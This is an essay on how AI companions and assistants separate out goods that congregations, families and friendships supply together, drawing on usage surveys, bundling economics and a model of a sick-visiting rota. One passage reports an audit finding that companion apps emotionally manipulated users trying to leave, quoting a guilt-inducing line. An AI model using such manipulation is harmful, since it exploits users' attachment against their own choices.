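# AI substitutes for relationships and the goods that families, congregations and friendships provide as a package

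## What does it mean to say that relationships come in bundles?

Families, congregations and friendships each provide several goods at once. Someone who joins a congregation for the singing also gets acquaintances, people to ask for help, people who notice when she is drinking too much, and a share in the work of looking after the others. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, AI systems have begun to offer some of these goods one at a time. A user can get conversation, advice or comfort at any hour without owing anything in return. Some of these systems are AI companions, such as Replika and Character.AI, which people use mainly for company, friendship or romance. More people use general-purpose AI assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, mostly for tasks and information, but they also confide in them.

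Suppose a woman with a young son belongs to a congregation with forty other members. They give her company after the service and at supper twice a month. One couple looks after the boy on Thursdays. A retired nurse advises her about her mother's medicines. After she loses her temper with the boy in public several times, an older man takes her aside and tells her she does it too often. Every few weeks, she takes her turn sitting with whoever is ill.

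These goods form a bundle because they all come from the same forty people, and a person who wants one of them also takes on the others and their burdens. She came for the company, but the rest of the group will not go on giving it for long if she never takes her turn sitting with the sick. Unbundling means supplying one of the goods on its own, as a paid nursery does with the Thursday childcare.

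A congregation is also an institution, an arrangement whose roles and expectations outlast any one exchange. If a member who makes visits moves away, someone else takes them over. A family is an institution in the same sense. Friendship fits this definition less well, because two friends make most of their own rules and the arrangement ends with them.

Dealing with forty people brings friction, meaning effort, waiting, disagreement and obligation. The couple is sometimes away on a Thursday, and the nurse has views on how the mother ought to live. Friction can do good, but not always, because the people who correct a member can also gossip about her or bully her. In exchange, the mother gets social capital, the networks, trust and norms of returning favours that let people act together and get help. This is why she can ring a man she barely knows at eleven at night when her car will not start.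 Several of her ties are multiplex, the sociologists' word for relationships that serve more than one purpose. The nurse advises her, sits beside her in the pew and, one winter, was the patient she visited.

### What an AI system can take over

Advice is the easiest part of the bundle to get separately. At two in the morning, an assistant can explain how two medicines interact without commenting on the mother's housekeeping. The nurse's one remaining advantage is that she has met the mother and knows things the daughter would not think to type.

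Company can be only partly separated from the other goods a relationship provides. An AI system can talk, remember last week's conversation and respond warmly, and some users experience this as companionship. But it cannot come to supper or introduce a user to other people, and it does not get lonely, so the user cannot keep it company in return.

Reproach is another good that AI can only partly supply. A model will criticise her conduct if she asks it to, but she has to raise the matter herself and tell it her own version, and she can close the window if she dislikes the answer. Much of the force of the older man's remark comes from the fact that he saw what happened, spoke without being asked, and will see her again on Sunday, however good or bad his advice is.

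An AI assistant can amuse a child, help with his reading or draft a message to a babysitter. But it cannot take charge of his care, because it cannot pull him out of the road or answer to his mother for what happened while she was out.

Of the things that come with belonging to a congregation, the duty to visit the sick is the hardest for AI to replace, and the one a member would have been least likely to choose. An assistant can remind her to visit and suggest what to bring, but it cannot take on her duty, and using it does not oblige her to anyone else. For the member who is ill, the good is that she has a duty to come. Having a chatbot to talk to at the bedside would be worth something to that member, but it would not provide a visit from another person.

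The parts of the bundle that are easiest to separate are those that consist of words. The rest require physical presence, a person who can be held accountable, or a claim on another person's time.

### Three claims about what could go missing

People who worry about unbundling often run together three claims that call for different evidence.

One claim is that some goods consist in the relationship. If the woman has wronged a friend, she wants that friend's forgiveness, and no one else can provide it. Economists and philosophers use the term "relational goods" for goods that exist only between particular people, who produce and enjoy them together. If this is right, a substitute cannot provide these goods, however much the technology improves, because they do not exist apart from the relationship. The claim does not mean that using AI for other goods ends a relationship. If the woman asks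 Claude about the medicines and still has supper with the nurse, she has not lost a friendship.

A different claim concerns by-product goods, which are benefits that arise from an activity people join for another reason. For example, a churchgoer asking a nurse in the congregation about medicines might hear that the nurse's nephew has a flat to let, although nobody goes to church to find a flat. If people attended less or talked to each other less, they would lose some of these benefits. The loss would be hard to see, since people rarely miss news they did not hear. It would also be fairly easy to repair, because a choir or a shared allotment that brought the same people together every week would provide them nearly as well.

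The remaining claim is that some goods may last only because people depend on each other in several ways. She puts up with the older man's reproach partly because his daughter minds her son, and the members keep up the sick visits partly because each expects to need one. If enough of these needs disappear, the relationship may end, and with it services that no AI system ever offered. People who have never used a chatbot could then lose out, such as a sick member who gets fewer visitors. A new choir would not restore these services unless its members came to need one another for something.

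A thought experiment separates the claims. Suppose that every member of a congregation acquires an excellent AI adviser tomorrow and that attendance does not change. Hardly any relational goods would disappear, because the friendships would continue, and most by-products would survive because people would still mingle after the service. Only the claim about dependence gives reason to expect trouble, since members might take reproach less seriously and the visiting rota might be harder to fill. If the members instead stopped meeting but kept telephoning their closest friends, the by-products would be the first goods to disappear.

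People often say that a chatbot cannot be a real friend. This is only the claim about relational goods, and it may well be true, but we can infer very little from it about whether sick people will have visitors.

### How many people use AI as company or confidant

Published figures for the United States range from 4% to nearly three quarters, mostly because the pollsters counted different things. For adults, the main sources are *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), which reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people in February 2026, and *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026), which reports an Elon University survey of about 4,000 internet users in May. For teenagers, McClain, Anderson and colleagues report Pew's results from autumn 2025. The advocacy group Common Sense Media surveyed 1,204 children in March and reported the results in *AI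 Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). The highest recent figure comes from *New JED Research Shows Link Between Teens' AI Use, Suicidal Thoughts* (2026), by The Jed Foundation, a mental health charity.

| Survey | Who | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | US adults | Ever use chatbots "for emotional support or advice" | 10% (20% of chatbot users) |
| Gottfried and colleagues | US adults | Ever use chatbots "for companionship" | 4% (8% of chatbot users) |
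| Rainie and Husser | Internet-using US adults | Use AI for "emotional or social purposes" | 27% |
| McClain and colleagues | Ages 13–17 | Have used chatbots for emotional support or advice | 12% |
| McClain and colleagues | Ages 13–17 | Have used chatbots for casual conversation | 16% |
| Common Sense Media | AI users aged 9–17 | Ever use AI for "discussing your feelings or personal problems" | 37% (5% daily) |
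| Common Sense Media | Ages 9–17 | Would turn to a chatbot first about feelings or personal problems | 5% |
| The Jed Foundation | Middle and high school students | Use AI when sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed | More than half |

Elon's 27% needs the most careful reading. Its list of uses included entertainment, which alone seems to have been enough to count someone as a companion user. About one in twelve of the sample use chatbots only a few times a year. Among them, the shares who reported sharing thoughts, seeking personal advice, easing loneliness, discussing feelings, roleplay or romantic chat add up to 56%, so at least 44% had done none of these things, yet all of them counted as companion users. The survey's announcement, which appears on the Social Science Research Council's *The Rise of AI Companions*, describes companion users as having built "bonds of connection, confidence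 and trust" with AI. But 45% of companion users told the pollsters that AI is "just a tool", like a search engine or a calculator, and only 17% called it somewhat like a friend or confidant.

On a stricter reading, the two adult surveys agree fairly well. Seventeen per cent of Elon's 27% is between 4% and 5% of internet-using adults, close to Pew's 4% for companionship. The 32% of Elon's group who discuss feelings with AI are about 9% of internet-using adults, close to Pew's 10% for emotional support or advice. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) puts the rate for the youngest adults at twice the overall rate.

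The figures for children vary more. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), which appeared that summer, defined companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want". That could include ChatGPT and Claude, as Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) explains. Pew's 12% and 16% date from a few months later. A Rithm Project survey cited in Hopelab's *Lessons From The Field AI Emotional Support* (2026) falls between the two, with 18% of teenagers using AI for personal and relational support.

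The Jed Foundation's figure is high partly because it covers the use of AI when overwhelmed, whatever the purpose. For example, a 17-year-old in Massachusetts told NPR in *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) that when she is overwhelmed with tasks, she has a chatbot put them in order.

In October, Common Sense Media (2026) published the newest survey, which measured free-time use of AI in general. Of 1,211 young people aged 9 to 17, 65% had used AI in their free time, but only 11% of the teenage users and 15% of the younger ones said they enjoy it "a lot". Such low figures would be surprising if most of these users were treating AI as a friend.

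In the March survey by Common Sense Media, 23% of children said they would take schoolwork to a chatbot before any person, compared with 12% for questions about health or the body and 5% for feelings or personal problems. The goods in the bundle are therefore separating unevenly, with children much readier to turn to a chatbot first for information than for emotional support. Among children who rated their happiness at six or less out of ten, however, 16% would take their feelings to a chatbot first.

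Records of what people type look very different from this. Chatterji and colleagues analyzed more than a million ChatGPT conversations and found that relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages, as cited by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* accordingly lists the idea of AI as therapist and companion as a myth.

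The two kinds of figure are consistent because surveys count people and usage records count messages. If a hundred users each send a hundred messages a month, and twenty of them spend ten messages each on a personal trouble, then 20% of the users confide in AI but only 2% of the messages are confidences. Zhao and colleagues found the same gap among 625 people they recruited who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Only about a fifth said that they had never used AI for social purposes, yet relationships and personal reflection accounted for just 3.2% of the conversations collected. Even a small share can be a large number of messages, since 1.9% of 2.5 billion messages a day is nearly 48 million.

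Classification widens the gap further. A request to soften the wording of an apology to a sister could easily be classified as writing, and a question about coping with a father's dementia as practical guidance, while the person who typed either might tell a pollster that it was emotional support. Even a single company's figures depend a good deal on where the boundaries are drawn. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* puts 11% of usage under "expressing", a wider category that includes personal reflection, exploration and play. ChatGPT's records exclude specialised companion apps, but this explains less of the gap, at least for adults, because 54% of Elon's companion users mostly use ChatGPT and 27% Gemini, against 1% for Character.AI.

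The other 98% of messages can also bear on relationships. OpenAI classes about half of all messages as "asking" and concludes that people value ChatGPT most as an adviser. The woman in the congregation got advice, among other things, from the nurse, and a question about medicines would not be counted in the 1.9%. Zhao and colleagues similarly point out that other people used to perform many of the functions that AI assistants now perform, or were at least present while someone did the work. It would take experiments to find out whether users see less of other people as a result, because the count of heartfelt messages cannot show this.

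## When does taking a bundle apart destroy something of value?

People who use AI may see less of one another without being worse off, because they may have found an easier way to get what they wanted. Economists have studied packages of goods in two ways. Those who study pricing ask why firms sell things together, and on their account customers often gain when the goods are sold separately. Those who study collective action ask how a group gets its members to contribute to something that also benefits people who contribute nothing. In such groups, breaking up the package can leave everyone worse off.

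### Why firms sell things in packages

American film distributors used to sell films in fixed blocks, so a buyer who wanted one film had to take the rest. The Supreme Court struck the practice down, reasoning that distributors were using popular films to force bad ones on buyers. In 1963 the Chicago economist George Stigler replied that a distributor would gain nothing by doing this. As Econlib's *George J. Stigler* explains the argument, an exhibitor who would pay $10,000 for *Gone with the Wind* and nothing for *Getting Gertie's Garter* will pay $10,000 for the two together, so the distributor might as well sell the good film alone.

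Stigler's own explanation was that buyers value the same films differently. Suppose exhibitor A would pay $8,000 for film X and $2,500 for film Y, while exhibitor B would pay $7,000 for X and $3,000 for Y. A distributor who sets one price per film and wants both exhibitors to buy both films can charge at most $7,000 for X and $2,500 for Y, which brings in $19,000. But A would pay $10,500 for the pair and B would pay $10,000, so selling the films as a block for $10,000 brings in $20,000. The amounts the two exhibitors would pay are proportionally closer for the pair than for either film.

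The exhibitors pay the extra $1,000. Compared with buying nothing, they are $1,500 better off in total under separate prices but only $500 better off under the block. If a court broke up this bundle, the exhibitors would save $1,000 and both would still show both films.

Adams and Yellen (1976), in *Commodity Bundling and the Burden of Monopoly*, added the cost of production, which made the answer less clear-cut. Kobayashi (2005), in *Does Economics Provide a Reliable Guide to Regulating Commodity Bundling by Firms?*, works through their example of four customers. Each values a pair of goods at 100 in total, but they divide the 100 differently: 55 and 45, 40 and 60, 90 and 10, 10 and 90. One good costs 30 to make and the other 20. If the seller prices the goods separately, the surplus (what the goods are worth to their buyers, minus the cost of making them) is 170, because some customers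 go without a good they value at more than it costs to make. If the seller offers only the pair, at 100, the surplus is 200, even though two customers each get a good they value at 10 that cost 20 or 30 to make. The surplus is highest, at 230, when the seller offers the pair at 100 and either good alone at 90.

*Bundling Information Goods* (Bakos and Brynjolfsson, 1999) showed that large packages work even better for the seller. One subscriber to an online service wants the sports scores and another wants the horoscope, but over hundreds of items these differences average out. Most people then value the whole package at about the same amount, and a single price can capture nearly all of that value. In one of the paper's cases, a package of a hundred goods lets the seller take at least 79% of the total value. As the package grows, fewer people go without it, and the buyers' share of the gain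 shrinks towards nothing.

Bundling items into a subscription works only if another copy costs almost nothing to supply, since otherwise the seller spends money on items that subscribers never use. It works well for songs and news articles and fairly well for a chatbot's answers, but not for a nurse's time.

In most of this work, customers seem to fare poorly under bundling. Schmalensee (1981), in *Commodity Bundling*, studied two goods whose values to buyers follow a bell curve and concluded that selling them only as a package apparently always leaves buyers worse off than selling them separately. If a congregation were a firm of this kind, its members would welcome a rival that sold companionship by itself.

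Stigler's theory may not fit even the films. Kenney and Klein, whose work Kobayashi summarises, found that the price of a block varied from place to place and that television stations often bid against one another for it. Distributors also broke up the blocks more often in towns with a single station, where bundling should be most common if Stigler is right. Kenney and Klein concluded that the blocks saved everyone the expense of inspecting minor films one at a time. A congregation saves its members similar effort, as it did for the woman in the earlier example, who never had to vet a nurse, a babysitter and a confidant separately. But an assistant that answers almost any question also saves people a search, so this is a weak reason to prefer the congregation.

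### Paying for one good with another

Most of the pricing models assume that packaging saves no costs and that customers value the package no more than the sum of its parts. Economists make these assumptions to isolate the effect of price, but families and congregations routinely save resources by providing goods together and create value beyond the separate goods.

Taking a bundle apart can destroy value when its goods are produced jointly, meaning that a single activity yields several of them. A church supper provides company, passes on news and gives an older man a chance to notice how a mother treats her son. *Easy Riders, Joint Production, and Public Goods* (Cornes and Sandler, 1984) models an activity that benefits both the person who does it and everyone else. In the usual theory, people do less for the common good when they expect others to do more. The paper shows that this can reverse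 if the private and shared benefits are complements, meaning that more of one makes people want more of the other. For instance, a member might enjoy visiting the sick more when the whole rota is running well, and so visit more often. If the others cut back, she would too.

The other is cross-subsidy, in which the surplus from a popular part of a bundle supports a costly or unpopular part. The standard account is by the economist Mancur Olson, who asked in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why any large group has a lobby. A farmer benefits from a farm subsidy whether or not he helped to pay the lobbyist, and his own dues will not determine whether the subsidy is granted, so he has good reason to keep his money. Yet farmers, doctors and trade unionists all had powerful lobbies. Olson argued that these lobbies were by-products of organisations that people joined for another reason, or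 because they had to.

The American Medical Association's lobbying, for example, depended partly on services that doctors could hardly do without. One doctor who founded a cooperative hospital lost his membership of the medical society, and his malpractice insurance with it. Econlib's example is the Illinois Farm Bureau, which sold farmers cheap car insurance and lobbied for subsidies.

Olson also stated that people will join such an arrangement only if the private benefit is worth more than its cost plus the dues for the lobby. An organisation facing perfect competition has no surplus to spend on a lobby. Olson added that social organisations can have a surplus too. A congregation's surplus consists largely of company that members cannot easily get elsewhere.

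Unlike chance news of a flat to let, which takes no effort to pass on, this kind of by-product requires someone's time. A sick visit takes up an afternoon, and the visitor needs a reason to give it.

### Ten members and a rota

In a hypothetical group of ten people in a small town, each member gets company worth 60 and gives up 30 in time, travel and dull conversation. Each also contributes 20 to a rota for visiting the sick. The visitors will see anyone in town, and anyone may fall ill, so each member's contribution is worth 2.5 to every resident. Ten contributions are worth 25 to each resident, so a member nets 60 − 30 − 20 + 25 = 35.

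Before AI, a member who left would have lost the company and kept 22.5 from the other nine members' visits. Staying was worth 35, so she stayed. She made her own visits because the group expected them of people who came to supper, not for the 2.5 that they brought her.

Now suppose that an AI's company nets 30, the same as the group's company before any visiting. A member who leaves alone gets that 30 and still benefits from the other nine members' visiting, for a total of 52.5. Every member gains 17.5 by leaving, however many others stay. So all ten leave and the rota ends. Each is left with 30, which is 5 less than before, though none of them made a mistake. Anyone else in town loses 25 without having had a say.

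An AI's company can break up the group even if it is worse than human company. A member gains by leaving once it nets her more than 12.5. If it netted 13, less than half of what the group's company nets, the group would still break up, and each former member would have 13, down from 35.

Letting people come to supper without joining the rota would not help either. A member who accepted that offer would net 52.5, the same as one who left for the AI system, and the rota would still end. In Adams and Yellen's example, the seller did best by offering the goods both separately and as a bundle, but those goods did not depend on one another.

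The outcome changes if the visitors see only members. The table compares the two rules, with AI company netting 30 throughout.

| Members remaining | Each member nets | Someone who has left nets, if visits go to anyone in town | Someone who has left nets, if visits go only to members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35 | – | – |
| 9 | 32.5 | 52.5 | 30 |
| 8 | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| 7 | 27.5 | 47.5 | 30 |
| 0 | – | 30 | 30 |

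Under the members-only rule, a full group of ten holds together, because anyone who left would get 30 instead of 35. After two departures, the remaining eight do equally well staying or leaving. After a third, the remaining seven net only 27.5 each and would do better to leave, and every further departure makes staying worse. Restarting the group is also hard, because at least nine people would have to return at the same time for each to get more than the 30 available at home.

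A few enthusiasts for AI companionship could break up a group that most members would rather keep. Suppose a group of ten has a net value of 35 to each member, while AI companionship has a net value of 36 to three of them and 30 to the other seven. The three leave and gain 1 each. The other seven then give up too, and lose 5 each. The ten are worse off by 32 in total, although the three who wanted to leave gained.

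If AI company nets each of the ten members more than 35, they all gain from the breakup. At 40, each is better off by 5 even with no rota. The town as a whole gains only if the members' gains outweigh their neighbours' losses. If the town has ten other residents who each got 25 from the visits, AI company would have to net each member more than 60.

### When the breakup is a loss

The same reasoning works with any numbers. Let *s* be the net value to each member of the group's company, *a* the net value of an AI's company, *c* the cost of a contribution, *b* the benefit of one contribution to each person, and *n* the number of members. When the visits go to anyone in town, members leave if *a* is greater than *s* − *c* + *b*, and they end up worse off if *a* is less than *s* − *c* + *nb*. In the example these limits are 12.5 and 35. The gap between them, (*n* − 1)*b*, is what one member's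 contribution is worth to the other members. If a contribution helped only the person who made it, the two limits would be equal, and people would leave only when leaving was better for the whole group.

So a breakup hurts the members when the bundle supports something worth more to them together than it costs, most of that benefit goes to people other than the one providing it, and the substitute is good enough to draw members away but not to make up for what they lose. It hurts them only if nobody else takes over providing it. If the town taxed each of the ten 20 and hired people to make the same visits, each would net 30 − 20 + 25 = 35, as before. That assumes a hired visitor is as good as a neighbour, which is doubtful for some kinds of visit and reasonable for others.

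Many bundles also support things that take more from members than they give back. Suppose each contribution to the rota added only 1.5 to each person's benefit. The rota would then take 20 from each member and return 15. Without AI, a member would still stay, because she would net 25 by staying and 13.5 by leaving, but the whole group would be better off keeping the suppers and dropping the visits. AI companionship netting 30 would release all ten from a bad arrangement. Olson saw that members who value a lobby's services will likewise keep paying even if its leaders spend the surplus on aims the members dislike, and he suspected this was why many lobbies took positions their members disliked. Someone who puts up with bullying because she has nowhere else to go for company is in a similar position.

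Stigler later found a gap in Olson's theory. Schneider and Pommerehne (1981), in *Free Riding and Collective Action*, explain his objection that a rational member should join a rival organisation that sells only the private good. The rival has no lobby to support, so it can charge less, and the member still benefits from whatever the old organisation's lobby achieves. An AI companion is very nearly such a rival. Stigler suggested that people might stay because they wanted different things from the shared good and could not influence it from outside. He therefore argued, in *Free Riders and Collective Action* (1974), that many firms in an industry have substantial reasons to take part in joint ventures. In the town, a woman whose mother is often ill might stay on the rota to make sure that someone visits on her mother's street.

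People are also less calculating than the ten members. Schneider and Pommerehne tested this on 47 economics students in Zurich who did not know they were in an experiment. A woman posing as a publisher's representative offered them advance copies of a textbook by their own professor, which nearly all of them could have used for their final examination. At first, only the highest individual bidders were to get a copy. The representative then said that every student would receive one if students at three universities together raised 4,200 Swiss francs. Finally, the students learned that a foundation would make up any shortfall, so a bid of half a franc would secure the book. Bids responded to the incentive to free ride, but the average was clearly above zero at every stage, and Schneider and Pommerehne judged the free riding rather modest.

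A single payment for a textbook is very different from years of visiting the sick, but the experiment suggests that the ten-member example overstates how fast a group would fall apart. In the example, leaving is worth 17.5 more than staying, so a member stays if letting the others down would bother her more than that. People who expect to keep meeting can also reward and punish one another over time, and some strict churches discourage outside pleasures so that members have less to leave for. The example shows how a group of decent, sensible people could lose something they all value, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

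### What Craigslist did to newspapers

Local newspapers offer the best-documented case of a cross-subsidy that a new technology removed. A paper used to contain classified advertisements, sports results and reports on local politics, and the advertisements helped pay for the reporting. Around 2000, classifieds brought in an average of 30% of newspapers' revenue, according to *The Surprising Link Between Craigslist, Classified Ads, and Political Polarization* (Stanford Graduate School of Business). Craigslist, a largely free classifieds website, started in San Francisco in 1995 and now covers more than 400 places in the United States.

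In *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers*, Djourelova, Durante and Martin (2025) used Craigslist's slow spread to separate its effect on newspapers from the many other changes the internet brought during the same years. Craigslist reached different counties at different times between 1995 and 2009, so the researchers could compare papers in counties it had entered with papers in counties it had not yet reached. They also compared papers that had relied heavily on classifieds before Craigslist came with papers that had not. Online news and social media could draw readers away from both kinds of paper, but a free classifieds site should do the most damage to papers that relied on classifieds.

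After Craigslist arrived, newspapers that relied on classifieds made significant cuts to their management and newsroom staff, including editors who covered politics. They published less political news, and readership fell, most of all among people with a strong interest in politics. Voters in these places also became more partisan, and ideologically extreme candidates ran for Congress more often and did better. The researchers describe the link between less exposure to local political news and changes in voting as an association, and it is the least certain of these findings.

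*Responses to Entry in Multi-Sided Markets* reports that after Craigslist arrived, papers with more classified revenue to lose cut their classified rates more, raised their subscription prices and lost circulation. Readers had to pay directly for more of what advertisers had been funding. Adweek's *Study*, describing research by professors at New York University and Harvard, puts the fall in those papers' advertising rates at 20%. In the model in Angelucci and Cagé (2017), *Newspapers in Times of Low Advertising Revenues*, a publisher has less reason to produce content that takes many journalists when advertisers will pay less, and the mix of readers changes as a result.

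This case closely resembles that of the ten members. Classified advertising was the popular part of the newspaper, as company is in the congregation, and few people would have paid separately for political reporting. People who advertised on Craigslist did not intend for newspapers to lose their politics editors. If the findings on elections are right, the effects also reached residents who had never bought the paper, much as the end of the rota harms people outside the group.

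This is good evidence that removing the popular part of a bundle can deprive another part of resources. The study does not compare the damage to political news with the benefit of free advertisements to millions of people, so it does not settle whether the change was a loss overall. A difference between newspapers and congregations also matters for any forecast about AI. A publisher who loses revenue has to make cuts, and can lay off an editor within weeks. When a congregation loses members, those who remain can do more, at least for a while, because it runs mostly on time and habit.

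### Who puts the pieces back together

The writer Drew Austin argues in Real Life's *Bundling and Unbundling* that newspapers lost the sense of community that people in one place developed by reading the same paper every day. That sense came from the audience the whole package brought together rather than from any one part of the paper, so in Austin's view no firm can split "community" off and supply it on demand to separate customers.

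That seems right about separate customers, because a community requires other people to belong to it too, and a firm cannot deliver that to one subscriber who wants nothing to do with the rest. But the argument does not show that only the old package could bring people together. A town that loses its paper may still have a football club, and people who meet through an online game sometimes become friends. Austin concedes that one could dismiss nostalgia for dead malls and Sunday papers as misremembering, and offers no measurements to settle the question. The essay is more persuasive as a warning that anyone who lists what an institution does and finds a substitute for each item will miss whatever the items produced together.

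Austin also observes that goods seldom stay unbundled for long. The apps that replaced parts of the newspaper are now bundled together on phones and social media platforms, along with advertising and data collection that readers didn't ask for. Facebook took photo sharing, birthday greetings and party invitations out of their old settings and combined them in one product. People like bundles because they leave fewer choices to make, and Bakos and Brynjolfsson's work explains why sellers like them too, at least when copies cost almost nothing to produce.

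AI products are already bundles. People who confide in ChatGPT can also have it write their letters and answer their questions about medicines, so they now get companionship and advice from a different bundle. The new bundle may well be more convenient than a congregation, but its surplus goes to the firm that owns the product. In a congregation, the value that members placed on companionship helped to keep up visits to the sick. The firm has no particular reason to spend its subscription revenue on such visits.

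The new owner may also be able to keep more of the surplus over time. The ten former members net 30 each from AI companionship only as long as the supplier doesn't change the price or the product. While the group existed, people would have gone back to its suppers if the supplier charged too much or filled the conversation with advertising. Once the group is gone, a sole supplier could take almost all of the 30 before users gave up the service. Competition between AI companies would limit this if users could switch easily, but Austin complains that the digital packages that replaced older arrangements are often harder to leave.

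## Which goods exist only between people?

In the example of the ten members, an AI's company and the group's company shared one scale of value, so enough of one could always make up for losing the other. That may be a mistake for relational goods, such as a friend's forgiveness. Economists, sociologists and philosophers have been trying since the 1980s to say which goods are relational and why.

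### Four definitions

In *Relational Goods*, the economist Bruni traces the idea to four writers who arrived at it between 1986 and 1989, though they did not all mean the same thing by it.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who took the idea from Aristotle, describes a relational good as one in which the relationship itself is the good. Her examples are friendship, mutual love and civic commitment. These goods are fragile because they begin and end with the relationship, so a person can lose them when somebody else dies or has a change of heart.

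The economist Benedetto Gui defined relational goods in 1987 as non-material goods that are tied to relations between people and are not consumed individually. He later analysed every meeting as an "encounter" that can produce something besides its official result. For example, a doctor and a patient produce a treatment and perhaps also some warmth or trust, and only the warmth and trust are relational goods.

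The political scientist Uhlaner (2015), in *Relational Goods and Overcoming Barriers to Collective Action*, restates a theory first published in 1989 to explain why people vote and demonstrate when, on Olson's reasoning, they would do better to stay at home. Relational goods exist only by mutual agreement, within an interaction, among "non-arbitrary others", meaning people who could not be replaced by just anyone. One example is the extra pleasure of watching a sunset with a friend rather than alone.

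The sociologist Pierpaolo Donati begins his account of relational goods with the group. His examples in *New Insights into Relational Goods* (Donati and Calvo 2014) include trust among families who help one another and the team spirit of a sports club. Such goods emerge from what people do together. Outsiders can benefit from them, but no single member can take them away from the group.

These writers disagree about how friendship relates to relational goods. Bruni reads both economists' definitions, including Uhlaner's, as making the relational good only one component of a friendship, whereas Uhlaner calls friendship the prototype of a relational good. The difference affects what an argument about AI can prove. On Nussbaum's definition, showing that a chatbot cannot be a friend comes close to showing that it cannot provide relational goods. On Gui's, two strangers in a shop can produce a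 relational good in five minutes, so one has to ask separately whether a chatbot can provide each thing people get from each other.

### What these goods have in common

Bruni lists seven properties of relational goods, several of which overlap. The importance of the other person's identity distinguishes these goods most clearly from ordinary purchases. Money also depends on mutual agreement, as Uhlaner points out, but a banknote is worth the same whoever hands it over. The degree to which identity matters varies. Someone in a theatre may enjoy sharing the play with strangers because she recognises them as people like her, and a campaigner may value belonging to a movement whose members she will mostly never meet.

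People also produce and enjoy these goods at the same time, and only by taking part. In Bruni's example of a trip among friends, one of them may do all the booking, but a traveller who makes no effort with the others gets no relational good from the holiday.

Relational goods also depend on motive. Bruni would say that guests who come to a dinner only to close a deal have had a dinner but produced no relational good. But good motives can arise unplanned. When a call from home interrupts a business meeting and the participants start talking about their children, they may produce a relational good.

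Finally, nobody can contract for these goods. Gui (1996), in *On “relational goods”*, describes them as assets that people build up in lasting relationships through coordinated actions that no contract can cover. A contract can oblige a paid companion to come on Tuesdays, but a court could hardly check whether he was glad to come. Payment can also destroy what the buyer wanted. Symons and Sanwoolu, in *Close Personal Relationships with People and Artifacts?*, draw an analogy with a professor who is known to take bribes. His high grades no longer show merit, so they are no longer worth paying for.

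Economists have not settled how to classify relational goods. A sandwich is a private good, because whoever eats it leaves none for anyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* quotes Paul Samuelson's definition of a public good as one that a person can consume without leaving less for others. Gui classes relational goods as local public goods, so a friendship is a public good shared by two people. Bruni and Uhlaner regard them as a third kind. A friendship requires both friends, whereas two visitors can admire the same painting without either needing the other to be there. Clean air is worth as much to one person whether or not anyone else breathes it. Even in a club, which can exclude people, it need not matter who the other members are.

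Suppose a supper is worth 8 to each of two friends, and arranging it takes the host effort equal to 10 on the same scale. Each supper leaves them better off by 6 in total but leaves the host worse off by 2, so neither gains by always hosting. If they take turns, each gains 6 over two suppers. A contract cannot ensure that they do this with good grace, so each has to trust the other to take the next turn, and there will probably be too few suppers. This is the familiar public goods problem, and Gui's label fits it. Bruni's point is about the supper itself, where a guest who sits in silence gets only the food. Both seem right. One friend can leave the other to do all the work of keeping a friendship going, but nobody can enjoy the friendship without taking part. Using an AI system requires no such trust, because the user never has to wonder whose turn it is.

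### Five things people want from one another

Company is the good that depends least on who provides it, and an AI system can supply much of it. Symons and Sanwoolu call much of what makes a conversation pleasant "detachable", meaning that a person can get it without a relationship. They imagine a pill that removes the need for company. Several trials have found that talking to an AI companion relieves loneliness for a while. But the enjoyment is not shared, because as far as anyone can tell, the user is not keeping anyone company in return.

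Being understood has two parts. One is that somebody accurately grasps what a person means, which AI systems often manage. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reports that the sense of "feeling heard" drives the relief from loneliness. The other is that somebody now knows. If the woman tells the nurse that she is frightened of becoming like her own mother, the nurse may treat her more gently next Sunday, or admit to the same fear. An assistant with a memory can return to the subject and adjust its tone, but it is disputed whether there is anyone there who knows. An AI system can therefore provide at most part of this good.

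Being chosen requires someone who could have chosen otherwise. Charles Barbour, reviewing a book on AI friendship in Open Forum's *Artificially yours…*, observes that choosing one friend means not choosing others, which is cruel to those left out. A companion app accepts anyone who agrees to its terms, so when it produces the words "I chose you", they single nobody out. Of all these goods, this is the one AI most clearly fails to supply, though a person whom nobody chooses does not get it from people either.

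Being needed is less exclusive. Any of the forty might do as a visitor for the sick member, but tonight it is this woman's turn, and the sick member will have a worse evening if she doesn't come. An AI system can at best imitate needing someone. In an audit that De Freitas describes, all five of the companion platforms studied used emotional manipulation when users tried to leave, including the reproach "I exist solely for you, remember?" A user who reads this might well feel needed, but if she closes the app, the company loses a little revenue and there is no good reason to think the companion is worse off.

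A shared history is partly a record, and software keeps better records than friends do. But it also consists of events that both people lived through and the ways each changed the other. The nurse remembers the winter when she was ill and the woman visited her, whereas a chatbot has only what the woman typed about it afterwards. The chatbot did take part in their months of conversation, but Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, points out that a provider can replace the model overnight and keep the log, so the record of the interaction continues without the original participant.

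### Can an AI system be a friend?

Philosophers have mostly discussed friendship as a whole. Most of them accept that friends care about each other for the other's own sake and are disposed to act on it. In *ChatGPT Is Not Your Friend*, Helton (2026) argues that a relationship with a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, fails this condition on both sides. On this view, the model can comfort a user but does not care about her, because it lacks consciousness, feelings and deep values. Nor can she act for the model's own sake, however devoted she is, because it has no good of its own. Repairs, similarly, are good for a car only in that they help it do what people want from cars. Lott and Hasselberger (2025), in *With Friends Like These*, likewise argue that nobody can sensibly be a friend to an AI agent, because that would mean caring about its good for its own sake.

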